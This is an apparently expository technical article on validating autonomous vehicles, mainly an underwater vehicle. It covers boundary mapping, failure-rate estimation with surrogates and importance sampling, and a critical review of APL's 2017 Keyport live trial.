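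A newer proposal is to wait until the number of kinds seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice, because feedback should have little effect by then. The supporting theorem assumes that all kinds are equally likely, but failure regions of very different sizes are not. In *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) describe a plan to test the proposal on real programs and on artificial ones where they know the right answer, but they have not yet published results.

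Statisticians can sometimes correct for uneven sampling by weighting each run by one over its chance of selection. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) combines adaptive exploration with such weights to describe failure sets and certify failure probabilities. Weighting cannot correct a search that always takes the highest-rated candidates and never selects from some areas. Reserving a fifth of the runs for random scenarios fixes this by giving every scenario some chance of selection. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) called for methods that work when the usual assumptions fail, but for boundary mapping it is easier to satisfy those assumptions by applying Good–Turing only to the random runs.

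### What testers can claim

A fresh set of random runs provides stronger evidence than any of these stopping rules. After the adaptive search ends, the tester stops changing the map and runs 3,000 new random scenarios. If every failure among them falls inside a mapped failure region, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that unmapped failures take up less than 0.1 per cent of the space. One failure outside the mapped regions raises that limit to about 0.16 per cent. The check is valid regardless of how the search chose its runs, and it doesn't depend on a kernel.

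The tester has to decide in advance how far outside the known failure regions a failure must be to count as a surprise, because a failure just beyond a known edge shows that the boundary is slightly misplaced. The limit then applies only to failures beyond that distance. If the tester adds a surprise to the map, the new map must be checked with another fresh set of runs.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that generating tests provides little assurance without an argument that the tests are adequate. For a campaign with a boundary search and 10,000 random runs, such an argument could support only some claims.

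| Claim | Is it defensible? |
|---|---|
| Failures take up less than 0.03% of this testing space | Yes, with 95% confidence, if none of the random runs failed |
| At least one run has entered every failure region that takes up 0.1% or more of this space | Yes, with 95% confidence, if a run inside a region always fails |
| The surrogate model shows that no other failure regions exist | Only if its kernel and other assumptions are right |
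| The search has found every region because new failures have stopped appearing | No |
| The vehicle has no other failure regions | No |

Even the defensible claims apply only to one version of the software, in one simulator, and to the factors that testers varied. They also depend on the range chosen for each factor. If a tester doubles the ranges of three factors without adding any failures, a failure region's share of the search space falls to an eighth, and finding it takes eight times as many random runs. The claim therefore has to include the ranges, because "less than 0.1 per cent" could describe a strip of water 2 metres wide or 200.

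## Does a boundary map show how often the system will fail?

The limits in the previous section are shares of the testing space. A failure rate is the share of in-service missions that fail, so it also depends on how often the vehicle will meet each scenario. A boundary map does not show how often that will happen, and neither does the share of failures among an adaptive search's runs.

Suppose a vehicle fails whenever an obstacle's position, *x*, is above 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

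| Where the scenarios come from | Share that fail |
|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 10% |
| Clustered on both sides of the boundary | About 50% |
| Real use, if *x* always stays below 0.5 | 0% |

The vehicle and its boundary are the same in every row. The 50 per cent comes from a search that puts about half its runs on each side of the boundary. Even the 10 per cent is a failure rate only if every position is equally common in service. For the same reason, the 57 per cent of runs that broke a safety rule in APL's revised mission isn't the vehicle's failure rate.

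What is missing is the *operational distribution*, *p*(*x*), which describes how often each scenario would occur in real use. Zhao and colleagues define the failure rate as

*P* = ∫ *f*(*x*) *p*(*x*) d*x*

where *f*(*x*) is 1 if the vehicle fails in scenario *x* and 0 if it doesn't. A boundary map is an estimate of *f*. The tester has to get *p* from somewhere else, such as traffic records or mission plans.

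A tester who knows *p* could skip the map, draw scenarios from *p* and count the failures. This is simple but takes many runs when failures are rare. According to *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026), estimating a failure rate near 10⁻ʳ with an error of 10 per cent takes about 10ʳ⁺² runs, so a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about a million. O'Kelly (2021) notes in *Accelerated Risk Assessment And Domain Adaptation For Autonomous Vehicles* that the better a vehicle performs, the harder its risk is to estimate accurately.

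### Two ways to recover the rate

One cheaper method is to integrate the surrogate model's predictions over the operational distribution. On an evenly spaced grid of scenarios, this means

*P* ≈ Σ *p*(*x*ᵢ) *ĝ*(*x*ᵢ) / Σ *p*(*x*ᵢ)

where *ĝ*(*x*ᵢ) is 1 if the surrogate predicts a failure and 0 otherwise. The sum needs no new simulations, so it can include millions of scenarios.

The alternative is importance sampling, which uses the real outcomes and corrects for the way the search chose them. If the search drew its *n* runs from a known distribution *q*, then

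*P* ≈ (1/*n*) Σ *f*(*x*ᵢ) *p*(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ)

In the example, suppose the search draws positions evenly between 0.8 and 1, so *q* is 5 there, and real positions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so *p* is 1. Half the runs fail, but each failure has a weight of one fifth, which gives the correct failure rate of 10 per cent. If real positions stay below 0.5, every weight is zero, so the estimate is zero too. That is correct only by chance, because none of the runs tested a position that will occur.

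So the tester has to know *q*, and *q* has to cover every place where the vehicle could fail in service. NNDV's runs don't come from a known *q*, so for an existing set of RAPT runs, fitting a surrogate and integrating its predictions is more practical.

### Small errors matter more when failures are rare

If positions are spread evenly, putting the boundary at 0.89 instead of 0.90 raises the failure rate from 10 to 11 per cent. If positions in service instead follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, a boundary at 0.90 is four standard deviations from the mean.

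| Estimated boundary | Failures per 100,000 missions | Compared with the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 23.3 | 7 times too high |
| 0.89 | 4.8 | 52% too high |
| 0.90 (correct) | 3.2 | – |
| 0.91 | 2.1 | 35% too low |

An error in the operational distribution can distort the estimated failure rate more. If the boundary is exactly right but the standard deviation is really 0.12, the vehicle fails 43 times in 100,000 missions, over 13 times as often as the tester expects. A standard deviation estimated from a dozen records would typically be off by that much. More records would improve that estimate, but few of them would come from the tail, where the failures are.

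### Bayesian safety validation

Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, designed an adaptive search to estimate the rate. It fits a Gaussian process to the pass/fail results and chooses three new runs in every round:

- one where the model is most uncertain;
- one near the predicted boundary;
- one drawn from the predicted failure regions in proportion to *p*.

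The sampling rules for exploration and for the boundary give more weight to common scenarios at first, then gradually weight rare ones equally. At the end, the method integrates the surrogate's predictions over the operational distribution.

The paper's main case was a neural network that finds the runway in camera images as an aircraft comes in to land. The search varied the angle of approach and the distance to the runway in a flight simulator, and counted a failure whenever the network didn't detect the runway. For the operational distribution, the paper assumed that angles were centred on 3 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, and that shorter distances were more common.

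The network failed in 571 of the 999 runs, or 57 per cent, but its estimated failure rate was only 0.58 per cent. Drawing 999 runs from the operational distribution would have produced only about six failures, and an estimate with a standard error of roughly 40 per cent of its value. The search's estimate settled after just over 400 runs, but this does not show that it was right, because nobody knows the network's true failure rate.

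The evidence for accuracy comes from three artificial problems with known answers. The table gives the error in the estimated rate after 999 runs. All the methods used the same surrogate and differed only in how they chose the runs.

| Problem | Latin hypercube | Sobol sequence | Bayesian safety validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large region, very rare in use | 45% | 51% | 0.7% |
| Two separate squares | 24% | 27% | 0.7% |
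| Three separate regions, common in use | 10% | 0.8% | 0.1% |

On the problem with one large region, about a third of the evenly spread runs failed, but 252,500 runs drawn from the operational distribution weren't enough to estimate the failure rate at all. The surrogate fitted to the Latin hypercube classified 99.2 per cent of the testing space correctly, but its estimate of the rate was off by 45 per cent because the few scenarios it misclassified included some of the most likely failures. On the problem with three regions, the adaptive search had a much smaller advantage, and a plain grid estimated the rate to within 0.3 per cent.

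Moss and colleagues then tried the rules separately on the two squares, with 90 runs each time.

| Rule for choosing runs | Share of runs that failed | Error in the estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration only | 4% | 4.4% |
| Boundary only | 41% | 94% |
| Failure regions only | 71% | 22% |
| All three | 30% | 3.6% |

The true failure rate was the same throughout, so the share of failed runs reflects the search rather than the system. The boundary rule did by far the worst, probably because it kept refining the edge of one square and missed the other. Even a precise map of one region is of little use for estimating a failure rate if most failures in service come from another. Exploration alone did almost as well as all three rules together, and with only five repeats the difference could be chance.

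When the same scenario can both succeed and fail, Moss and colleagues draw runs at random in proportion to the acquisition function instead of always choosing the point where it is highest. This gives them the sampling distribution *q* that they need for the importance weights. On a simple navigation task with a failure rate of 0.041 per cent, about 9 per cent of the search's runs failed, so the estimate of the failure rate varied less than it did with ordinary sampling.

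In 2023, they reported that the method was supplementing the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification process for an autonomous cargo aircraft. They warned that the estimated failure rate depends largely on the operational distribution, and recommended learning that distribution from flight data.

### Boundary first or failures first?

Booth and Renganathan have since argued both sides of where a small budget of runs should go. In *Two-stage Design for Failure Probability Estimation with Gaussian Process Surrogates* (2024), they begin with a boundary search. In an example with two inputs and 150 runs, the estimated failure rate stopped improving after about 100 runs. Their method therefore stops searching once the estimate has settled. It then draws millions of scenarios from *p* and uses the remaining runs on those whose predicted outcomes are least certain, much as the U rule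 does.

On three of four test functions, this did better than continuing the boundary search, and on the fourth it did about equally well. The functions had failure rates from 1 to 43 in 100,000, and the budgets ranged from 150 to 600 runs. Importance sampling was roughly right on average, but single estimates varied too much to be useful.

They also applied the method to a simulator of airflow around a wing, which has seven inputs and takes nearly half an hour per run. Two separate searches of 500 runs estimated failure rates of 0.000337 and 0.000343. Ordinary sampling would need about 300,000 runs, or some 17 years on one machine, for an error of 10 per cent. The agreement between the two searches is encouraging, but both used the same kind of surrogate and could have missed the same failure region.

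Two years later, the same researchers took the opposite view in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (Renganathan and Booth, 2026), arguing that the choice of *q* matters most. The ideal *q* draws only scenarios that fail, in proportion to *p*. Every run then has a weight of *P*, so a single run would give the right answer. Constructing this *q* requires already knowing *P*, so the researchers approximate it with a surrogate. They also draw some runs directly from *p* so that the search never permanently ignores a region.

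Their estimate adds a correction to the surrogate's predicted rate:

*P* ≈ *P*surrogate + (1/*n*) Σ [*f*(*x*ᵢ) − *ĝ*(*x*ᵢ)] *p*(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ)

Suppose the surrogate puts the boundary at 0.89 when it is at 0.90, and positions in service are spread evenly, so the predicted failure rate is 11 per cent. The tester draws new runs evenly between 0.8 and 1. Five per cent of them land between 0.89 and 0.90, where the surrogate wrongly predicts failure, and each counts for −0.2. The average correction is −1 percentage point, which lowers the estimate to 10 per cent.

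| Test | Inputs | True failure rate | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial function | 2 | 0.002 | About 100 |
| Same function, stricter threshold | 2 | 0.00009 | About 200 |
| Bending beam | 4 | 0.00035 | About 75 |
| Shaft under bending and twisting | 5 | 0.0000047 | Under 100 |

The method needs far fewer runs than ordinary sampling, which would take about 21 million for the shaft. But the beam and the shaft are short, continuous formulas, and Renganathan and Booth acknowledge that discontinuities could slow the method down. The method also needs numerical inputs and a known *p*.

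The correction has a weakness too, because it uses all the runs so far, most of which also trained the surrogate. A Gaussian process without noise reproduces the scores it was trained on, so those runs can't be used to measure its errors. A tester should compute the correction from runs that were not used to train the surrogate.

Other work puts limits on the error. *Algorithms and Scientific Software for Quasi-Monte Carlo, Fast Gaussian Process Regression* (2025) derives intervals for the failure rate by assuming that the simulator behaves like a draw from a Gaussian process, an assumption that is doubtful for software that changes plans abruptly. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* gives importance sampling a guarantee that holds for a finite number of runs, with a stated accuracy and confidence level.

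Failure rates are harder to estimate for realistic vehicles than for these test problems. Moss, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment*, warn that a rate based on a surrogate is only as accurate as the surrogate, and that this accuracy is hard to ensure when several road users interact over time. In *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026), a surrogate that predicted how close a drone would come to obstacles transferred poorly to missions with different flight paths. Estimating a failure rate across many kinds of mission therefore requires runs from each kind.

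*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) used two learned sampling methods on a commercial autonomous trucking system and found rare failures where ordinary random testing found none. The random tests are still useful for estimating how often the system fails, because if a tester draws *n* runs from the operational distribution and none fails, the 3/*n* limit from the previous section applies to the failure rate itself.

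### Should a map count towards acceptance?

The case for the map is strongest when nobody knows the operational distribution, which is normal for a new vehicle. Mullins and colleagues define resilience as the ability to perform a mission reliably across a wide range of changing and uncertain environments, and that definition doesn't depend on how common each environment is. If the vehicle moves to new waters within the tested ranges, the map still applies and only *p* changes. The map can also help an operator change *p*. In the example, a rule against entering places where *x* is above 0.85 would prevent all the failures, with some margin, whatever the failure rate was before.

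A search can also make a vehicle safer without measuring how safe it is. Zhao and colleagues model a system with one failure region, which developers repair completely once a test enters it. If the region causes failures at rate *P* and each test enters it with probability *d*, the expected failure rate after *t* tests is *P*(1 − *d*)ᵗ. If *P* is 0.1 per cent and the search enters the region in 1 per cent of its runs, the expected rate after 300 runs is about 0.005 per cent, compared with 0.074 per cent if the runs are drawn from the operational distribution.

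The advantage reverses if the search enters the region less often than ordinary use would. Searches can also find faults that rarely cause failures. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60 per cent of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

A boundary map doesn't help a tester check whether a vehicle meets a required success rate, such as completing 90 per cent of missions. The success rate depends on the mix of missions, so the tester needs to draw test missions from the operational distribution, meaning the missions expected in use and how often each occurs. If the vehicle completes 29 of these tests in a row, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that it meets the 90 per cent requirement. For a 99 per cent requirement, the vehicle must complete 299 in a row. Tests chosen for being near a boundary can't count towards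 either total.

When the distribution is uncertain, a sensible compromise is to report a separate failure rate for each type of mission. The overall rate is the average of these rates, weighted by how common each type is. Suppose a vehicle fails on 0.1 per cent of open-water transits and 8 per cent of missions in crowded harbours. Its overall failure rate is 0.5 per cent if harbour missions make up 5 per cent of its work, and 1.7 per cent if they make up 20 per cent. With separate rates, the officials who accept the vehicle can see which uses meet the requirement. Each rate still needs representative runs of that type of mission, but a boundary map can show where to draw the lines between types.

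All these rates describe the simulated vehicle. In an illustrative case from Zhao and colleagues, near misses occur in 17 of 500 real scenarios (3.4 per cent) and 45 of 2,000 simulated ones (2.25 per cent). They calculate a chance of about 83 per cent that the two rates agree to within 2 percentage points, short of the 95 per cent they wanted. The comparison is harder when failures are rare, because a small set of live runs will usually contain none.

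## How are live tests chosen from the map, and did its predictions hold in the water?

Only live runs can show how far a real vehicle differs from the simulated one, and testers may have time for only a couple of dozen at a range. In November 2017, APL took ten scenarios from a RAPT map and ran them on a real underwater vehicle at Keyport. The simulator predicted many of the vehicle's decisions correctly, but not the currents or the vehicle's speed. Two of the five boundaries that APL set out to test appeared only after it altered the scenarios.

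### Preparing the vehicle and the simulator

The vehicle was an OceanServer Iver2, which is about 1.5 metres long and weighs about 27 kilograms. It navigated with GPS, a compass, an inertial unit and a Doppler velocity log, which uses sound pulses to measure speed over the seabed. It had no sonar for detecting obstacles, so a simulated one reported the mission's no-go areas to the autonomy software as solid obstacles. A "collision" at Keyport therefore meant that the vehicle had entered a no-go area.

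According to Mullins, APL engineers prepared the simulator by measuring the vehicle's buoyancy, drag and speed in the Chesapeake Bay, along with its battery drain at different motor loads. They added realistic navigation drift and built new tidal files from stations near Keyport, using averaged data for September and November.

RAPT then chose 30,000 scenarios for the revised 13-parameter mission by global search and another 120,000 adaptively. Roughly 123,000 of the runs were valid, and 93 per cent of those completed the mission, so ten scenarios drawn at random for the live tests would have had a 48 per cent chance of including no mission failures.

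### Five decisions to test

APL had room for 24 live runs. It planned to run ten scenarios twice each and keep the other four runs for surprises. The ten scenarios formed five boundary pairs, each meant to show a different decision.

Mullins found the pairs by identifying the detailed scores that most influenced overall success and using sub-clustering to locate the boundaries in those scores. He kept the five that seemed most relevant to the vehicle's performance and easiest to reproduce in the water.

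| Pair | Predicted behaviour on one side | Predicted behaviour on the other |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No-go collision | Crosses a no-go area on the way to the first waypoint | Stays out of the no-go area |
| 2. Waypoint abort | Abandons the second waypoint because a no-go area is too close | Tries to reach the waypoint and crosses the no-go area |
| 3. Mission abort | Has time to complete the mission areas | Leaves early to reach the transmission area before the window closes |
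| 4. Mission return | Transmits, then goes back to finish the last mission area | Transmits, then heads for the recovery point |
| 5. Early transmission | Transmits early, which saves fuel, and completes everything | Lacks the fuel for two full crossings of the area and fails its mission |

Pairs 1 and 2 depend mainly on where the no-go areas are, while the other three depend on time and fuel. This difference mattered because the simulator's biggest errors affected time and fuel.

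### Checking the water around each test

The two scenarios in each pair were between 0.25 and 0.34 apart. These distances are large on axes that run from 0 to 1, probably because the runs covered the testing space thinly. If 123,000 runs were spread evenly over 13 equally important parameters, a typical run would be at least 0.4 from its nearest neighbour. Other boundaries could easily lie in gaps this wide.

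Mullins therefore ran what he calls a *dithering study*. He produced 2,000 variants of each of the ten scenarios by making small random changes drawn from a normal distribution. APL simulated the variants and used sub-clustering to find every behaviour that occurred near the planned tests.

| Pair | Boundary distance in the first map | Distance after dithering, for each scenario | Nearest boundary after dithering |
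|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.10 and 0.26 | No-go collision, as planned |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.05 and 0.04 | Mission return, a different decision |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.05 and 0.04 | Mission abort, but a different mission area for one scenario |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.05 and 0.07 | Mission abort |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.05 and 0.07 | Transmission, as planned |

The distances for pairs 2 to 4 are doubtful and need checking against the original data. The published table repeats pair 3's scenario numbers for pair 4, although the text gives pair 4 different ones, and pairs 2 and 3 have identical distances after dithering. Somebody may have copied entries between rows. The broad finding doesn't depend on the table alone, because Mullins also writes that most of the scenarios were much closer to a boundary than the first map had indicated.

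This finding complicates one of his main ideas, that distance from a boundary can measure how certain the vehicle's performance is. On a thinly sampled map, a scenario can look far from a boundary only because no runs have sampled the space between them. Before relying on that distance, a tester should measure it again with extra runs around the scenario.

### Boundaries that cross and boundaries that run side by side

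The dithering study exposed two arrangements of boundaries, which have different consequences for a live test.

*Orthogonal sub-boundaries* cross because they belong to independent decisions. In pair 2, the vehicle's decision about whether to abandon a waypoint depends on the position of a no-go area. The variants showed that the vehicle was also close to changing a later decision about whether to resume its mission after transmitting, which depends on fuel. An error in the simulated fuel use could flip the later decision, but the pair would still show the decision that APL wanted to test.

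*Parallel sub-boundaries* lie close together, with only a thin strip of one behaviour between neighbouring boundaries. In pair 3, a small change in the length of the transmission window could affect whether the vehicle completed one, two or three mission areas. Suppose it completes one area if the window lasts less than 40 minutes, two if it lasts 40 to 42 minutes, and three if it lasts longer. A tester who wants to see the change from two to three would choose windows of 41 and 43 minutes.

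| Error in the simulator | Areas completed with a 41-minute window | Areas completed with a 43-minute window | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | Shows the intended boundary |
| Real vehicle acts as if the window were 2 minutes shorter | 1 | 2 | Shows the wrong boundary |
| Real vehicle acts as if the window were 2 minutes longer | 3 | 3 | Shows no boundary |

The variants near pair 4 were arranged the same way. For pairs 3 and 4, APL also prepared altered versions with the two scenarios further apart. In pair 3 it made the longer window longer and the shorter one shorter, and in pair 4 it raised one starting battery level and lowered the other. APL planned to run the original scenarios first and switch to the altered ones if the vehicle didn't behave as predicted.

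### Four days at Keyport

The trial ran from 14 to 17 November 2017. The team soon found that the tidal files bore almost no relation to the currents the vehicle met. Mullins also reports that the vehicle travelled faster than the simulator had commanded. It therefore behaved as if the time windows were later and the battery fuller than they were.

He calls this *execution bias*. Random disturbances make repeated runs of one scenario differ, but execution bias shifts all the results in a similar way, as if every boundary on the map had moved.

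| Pair | What the vehicle did |
|---|---|
| 1 | Reproduced the simulated behaviour on both sides of the boundary |
| 2 | Made the predicted waypoint decisions, but had more fuel than expected and continued its mission after transmitting |
| 3 | Behaved the same way in both original scenarios; the boundary appeared after APL changed the window lengths |
| 4 | Behaved the same way in both original scenarios; a lower battery level moved one across the boundary, but the vehicle then turned back earlier than predicted |
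| 5 | Reproduced the simulated behaviour on both sides, with only one run of each scenario because the weather became unsafe |

Pair 4 shows how hard it is to choose an alteration in advance. APL knew the boundary was close, but it underestimated how sensitive the vehicle was to fuel and transmission time. The altered scenario tested the right decision, but the vehicle did not follow the predicted path.

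Mullins doesn't explain why the tidal files were so wrong, but the averaging may have contributed. Tides arrive roughly 50 minutes later each day, so averaging a month of currents by clock time would largely cancel out strong flows in opposite directions. A forecast for the days of the trial would avoid this.

The timing is also inconsistent. The transmission window was supposed to open between 30 and 60 minutes after the start, but each live scenario was supposed to take less than 30 minutes. APL may have shortened the windows for the live runs. Anyone repeating the trial would need to know whether it did, because pairs 3, 4 and 5 all depend on time.

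### Was the vehicle faster or slower than the simulation?

Mullins first writes that the vehicle was faster than simulated, but he blames its slower speed when discussing pair 3 and refers to slower speeds again in his closing discussion of the trial.

Both explanations make sense for the pairs they describe. A vehicle that finishes its journeys sooner, with more charge left, would continue its mission in pair 2 and would turn back in pair 4 only if it started with less charge. A slower vehicle would have to leave for the transmission area earlier, as it did in pair 3.

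One of the two statements could be a mistake. The wrong currents could also have produced both effects, since a current that speeds a vehicle up on one leg slows it down on the way back. In that case, execution bias would have moved some boundaries one way and some the other, depending on the route and the state of the tide, instead of shifting the whole map in one direction.

This is a serious gap for someone correcting the simulator, because raising the simulated speed would improve the predictions for pairs 2 and 4 but worsen those for pair 3.

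### How strong is the evidence?

Mullins considers the trial a success. He says APL predicted the behaviour in every live scenario, either in the original search or in the dithering study, and confirmed that the boundaries existed on the real vehicle. He also calls it the first study to use search-based testing to generate field tests.

The original predictions were less accurate than this suggests. Three of the five pairs fell on opposite sides of their boundaries without any changes, and in one of those three the rest of the path was wrong. If each scenario had only two possible outcomes, random guesses would get both scenarios right in at least three of five pairs about 10 per cent of the time. Guessing a whole path correctly is much less likely, so pairs 1 and 5 are better evidence than the count alone.

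Counting the dithering study as a prediction also makes it easier to call the prediction correct. If 2,000 variants of a scenario produce several behaviours, the prediction is correct whenever the real vehicle does any of them. In the variants around pair 3, the simulated vehicle completed one, two or three mission areas, so few outcomes could have contradicted the prediction. The range was still useful because it prepared APL for what might happen. A stricter trial would also record, before the vehicle entered the water, how likely each behaviour was.

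The set-up also made agreement more likely. APL had written the autonomy software, and the same decision rules ran in the simulator and on the vehicle, so both should make the same decision when they receive similar values for position, time and fuel. Because the sonar was simulated, the software never had to interpret a real echo, and the trial couldn't reveal errors in detecting obstacles. The trial did test the simulated physics, including motion, battery use and currents, which is where the simulator was wrong.

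The trial therefore provides good evidence that a tester can take scenarios from a RAPT map, run them on real hardware and see the vehicle change its decisions. It provides little evidence that RAPT chooses better live tests than people do, because APL had no comparison group of scenarios chosen by experts or at random. A first step would have been to split the 24 runs equally between boundary scenarios and scenarios designed by Keyport's engineers, then count the new faults each group revealed.

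Any live run would probably have exposed the bad tidal files. One advantage of boundary pairs is that a modest simulator error can change their outcome, whereas a vehicle with plenty of time and fuel might complete its mission despite the error. But a changed outcome doesn't identify the error, so the team would still need to look at speeds, times and battery readings.

### Leaving room for simulator error

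Choosing a pair of scenarios for a live test involves a compromise over how far apart they are. The closer they are, the more their difference helps to explain the change in behaviour, but the less execution bias it takes to put both on the same side of the boundary.

Suppose the simulator's error shifts the boundary by an unknown amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. The tester places the scenarios at equal distances on either side of the predicted boundary.

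| Distance of each scenario from the predicted boundary | Chance that the pair still straddles the real boundary |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 31% |
| 0.05 | 68% |
| 0.10 | 95% |

A margin of 0.10 looks sensible unless another boundary is 0.06 away, as might happen with parallel boundaries. A margin narrow enough to avoid the second boundary would then be too narrow for the first. The tester can improve the simulator first, choose another place along the boundary, or use three or four scenarios in a row instead of two. The longer row takes more runs, but it can show which way the boundaries have moved.

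The likely error is larger for some parameters than for others. APL could place a no-go area exactly where it wanted because the area existed only in software, but it couldn't set the current. For parameters they can't set, testers should either wait for suitable conditions or choose scenarios whose outcomes don't depend much on those parameters.

### Covering different behaviours and getting the vehicle back

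APL was right to choose one pair per decision, because with so few runs, testing the same decision at five places along one boundary would add little. Testers can use a map to check that the chosen scenarios also end in different performance modes, and then prioritize the decisions with the worst consequences.

Boundary tests deliberately put the vehicle close to failure, so testers have to consider recovery when choosing which tests to run. Virtual obstacles are one way to reduce the risk. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems recommends combining live and simulated elements when an encounter is risky. A tester could also give the software a low battery reading while the real battery has enough charge to get home.

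The guidebook also recommends *runtime assurance*, which adds a separate, predictable controller that monitors the vehicle and takes over if it is about to do something unsafe. This allows riskier experiments, but if the controller takes over 30 metres from an obstacle, testers don't learn whether the vehicle would have turned by itself at 20. They should record every takeover as an outcome and save the command the autonomy software was about to carry out.

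### Why some tests should be far from any boundary

Boundary pairs test places where the map predicts a change, but some live runs should also check the large areas where it predicts none. Four random runs in a supposedly safe area have a 94 per cent chance of exposing a problem that affects half of it, but only a 34 per cent chance if the problem affects a tenth. These runs can check for large errors, but estimating a failure rate requires a much larger set of representative missions.

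Test length also matters. At under 30 minutes each, all 24 runs at Keyport would have added up to less than 12 hours. GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy Mission Shows Promise of Autonomous Boats for Pacific Ops* describes a much longer test, in which a 38-foot uncrewed boat operated without an escort for eight days, 400 nautical miles off California. It met ordinary traffic and waves of 7 to 8 feet, and ran on one engine for 48 hours to save fuel. Spencer Holloway, who directs future capabilities at the Navy's Point Mugu Sea Range, told the publication that short, scripted demonstrations aren't enough to understand autonomy. Faults that build up over days wouldn't appear in any of APL's scenarios, no matter where on the map those scenarios were.

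A tester with 24 runs might divide them like this.

| Purpose | Runs |
|---|---|
| Simple journeys to measure speed, current and battery use | 3 |
| Five boundary pairs, with each scenario run once | 10 |
| Repeats or altered versions of pairs that gave unexpected results | 5 |
| Random scenarios well away from known boundaries | 4 |
| Reserve for bad weather and equipment faults | 2 |

This plan uses fewer runs for automatic repeats than APL's plan. Repeating a scenario is most useful when its result is surprising or when the simulator predicts that the outcome could vary, but even then two matching runs are weak evidence.

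The order matters too. The simple journeys should come first, since what they reveal can change the choice of boundary scenarios.

### Updating the map after each run

Mullins concluded from the trial that testers should expect some execution bias. He suggested developing a way to automatically identify this bias and apply it to the remaining predictions as testing proceeds.

A simple version needs only a prediction, a measurement and an idea of how reliable each one is. Suppose the tester expects no shift in a boundary but considers the standard deviation of that expectation to be 0.05. A live run then provides a measurement of the shift, based on travel times and battery use, that also has a standard deviation of 0.05. Because the two are equally reliable, the best estimate lies halfway between them. After *n* such runs with an average measured shift of *m*,

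estimated shift = *m* × *n*/(*n* + 1)

standard deviation = 0.05/√(*n* + 1)

| Live runs | Average measured shift | Estimated shift | Standard deviation | Margin for a 95% chance of straddling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0.050 | 0.098 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.040 | 0.035 | 0.069 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.064 | 0.022 | 0.044 |

After four runs, the tester can move the remaining pairs to the new estimate of the boundary and place the two scenarios in each pair less than half as far apart as before. This is possible because the measurements are continuous, whereas a pass or fail result would show only which side of the boundary the vehicle was on.

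The calculation assumes that every boundary shifts by the same amount, which may not have been true at Keyport, so it is better to find the cause of the error. Suppose a vehicle travels along a straight line at 1.8 metres per second and returns at 1.2. If the current is steady and runs along the line, the vehicle's own speed is the average, 1.5 metres per second, and the current is half the difference, 0.3. Two short legs can therefore separate a speed error from a current error, and would have helped to show whether the Iver2 was fast or slow.

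APL could then have corrected the simulator and repeated the dithering study. Even if the simulator ran no faster than real time, 1,000 machines could run 20,000 half-hour missions in 10 hours, so a team could take new scenarios to the range the next morning.

### Combining simulated and live results

Separating the causes is harder for more complicated errors. In *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation*, Freeman, Kerr and colleagues (2023) reviewed research on checking simulators. They found that the basic methods were well established, but one remaining difficulty was telling an error in the model from uncertainty about its inputs. At Keyport, the vehicle's speed was part of the model and the tidal file was an input.

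Freeman and colleagues also developed Bayesian methods for combining results from contractors' tests, simulations and later government tests. These methods are useful when live runs are scarce, but simulated runs are so numerous that they can outweigh the live ones. For example, if a vehicle fails in 100 of 1,000 simulated missions and in 4 of 10 live missions of the same kinds, counting every run equally gives a failure rate of about 10%, although the live rate is 40%.

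| How much a simulated mission counts | Combined failure rate |
|---|---|
| The same as a live mission | 10.3% |
| One hundredth of a live mission | 25% |
| Nothing | 40% |

With equal weights, the live results barely change the answer, even though they suggest that the simulator is too optimistic. The weight should depend on how well the simulator has predicted earlier live runs. The live missions also have to be representative, so this calculation should exclude results from boundary pairs.

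The 2025 guidebook recommends analysing live and simulated data together to find where the simulator differs from reality. It advises testers to compare the variation in results as well as the average. This would catch a simulator that predicts the right average path but makes the vehicle too steady, which would make the vehicle's fuzzy performance boundaries look sharp.

When an error has no simple cause that engineers can correct, a tester can fit a second surrogate model to the differences between live and simulated scores, then add its prediction to each new simulated score. With 24 live runs and 13 parameters, this model would have very little data on most of the testing space. It would be most useful near completed live runs, or for errors that depend on only one or two parameters. Parashar and colleagues follow a similar principle in their weighting method, which gives less resource-intensive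 runs more influence where they agree with more intensive ones.

### What US test guidance recommends

The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook broadly supports APL's approach. It describes boundary regions as important places to run live tests that check a simulator, and lists RAPT as one of three tools for finding them. It also warns that the method needs sufficiently representative models and that simulation should complement rather than replace live testing.

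The guidebook's advice on simulators covers some of the weaknesses of the Keyport trial. It says testers should use the vehicle's actual autonomy software where practical, as APL did, but that independent, government-owned simulators are preferable because they keep the evaluation separate from the developer's goals. It also warns that small, cheap vehicles may not behave like the larger ones they stand in for. The Iver2 was such a stand-in, and it ran APL's own substitute for the autonomy software that Keyport might be asked to test.

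The guidebook also describes a more general way to choose live tests. Testers first work out how much a better decision about the system would be worth, then use simulations to predict how much each possible set of live tests would improve what they know. If the officials who must approve the vehicle are unsure about a safe area, this method could justify a test there, even though a rule based only on boundaries would exclude it.

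Other documents address simulator approval and later stages of testing. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for T&E Guidebook* (2025) covers developmental testing, which takes place while a system is still changing. It treats checking simulators and accrediting them (officially approving them for a particular use) as part of continuous validation.

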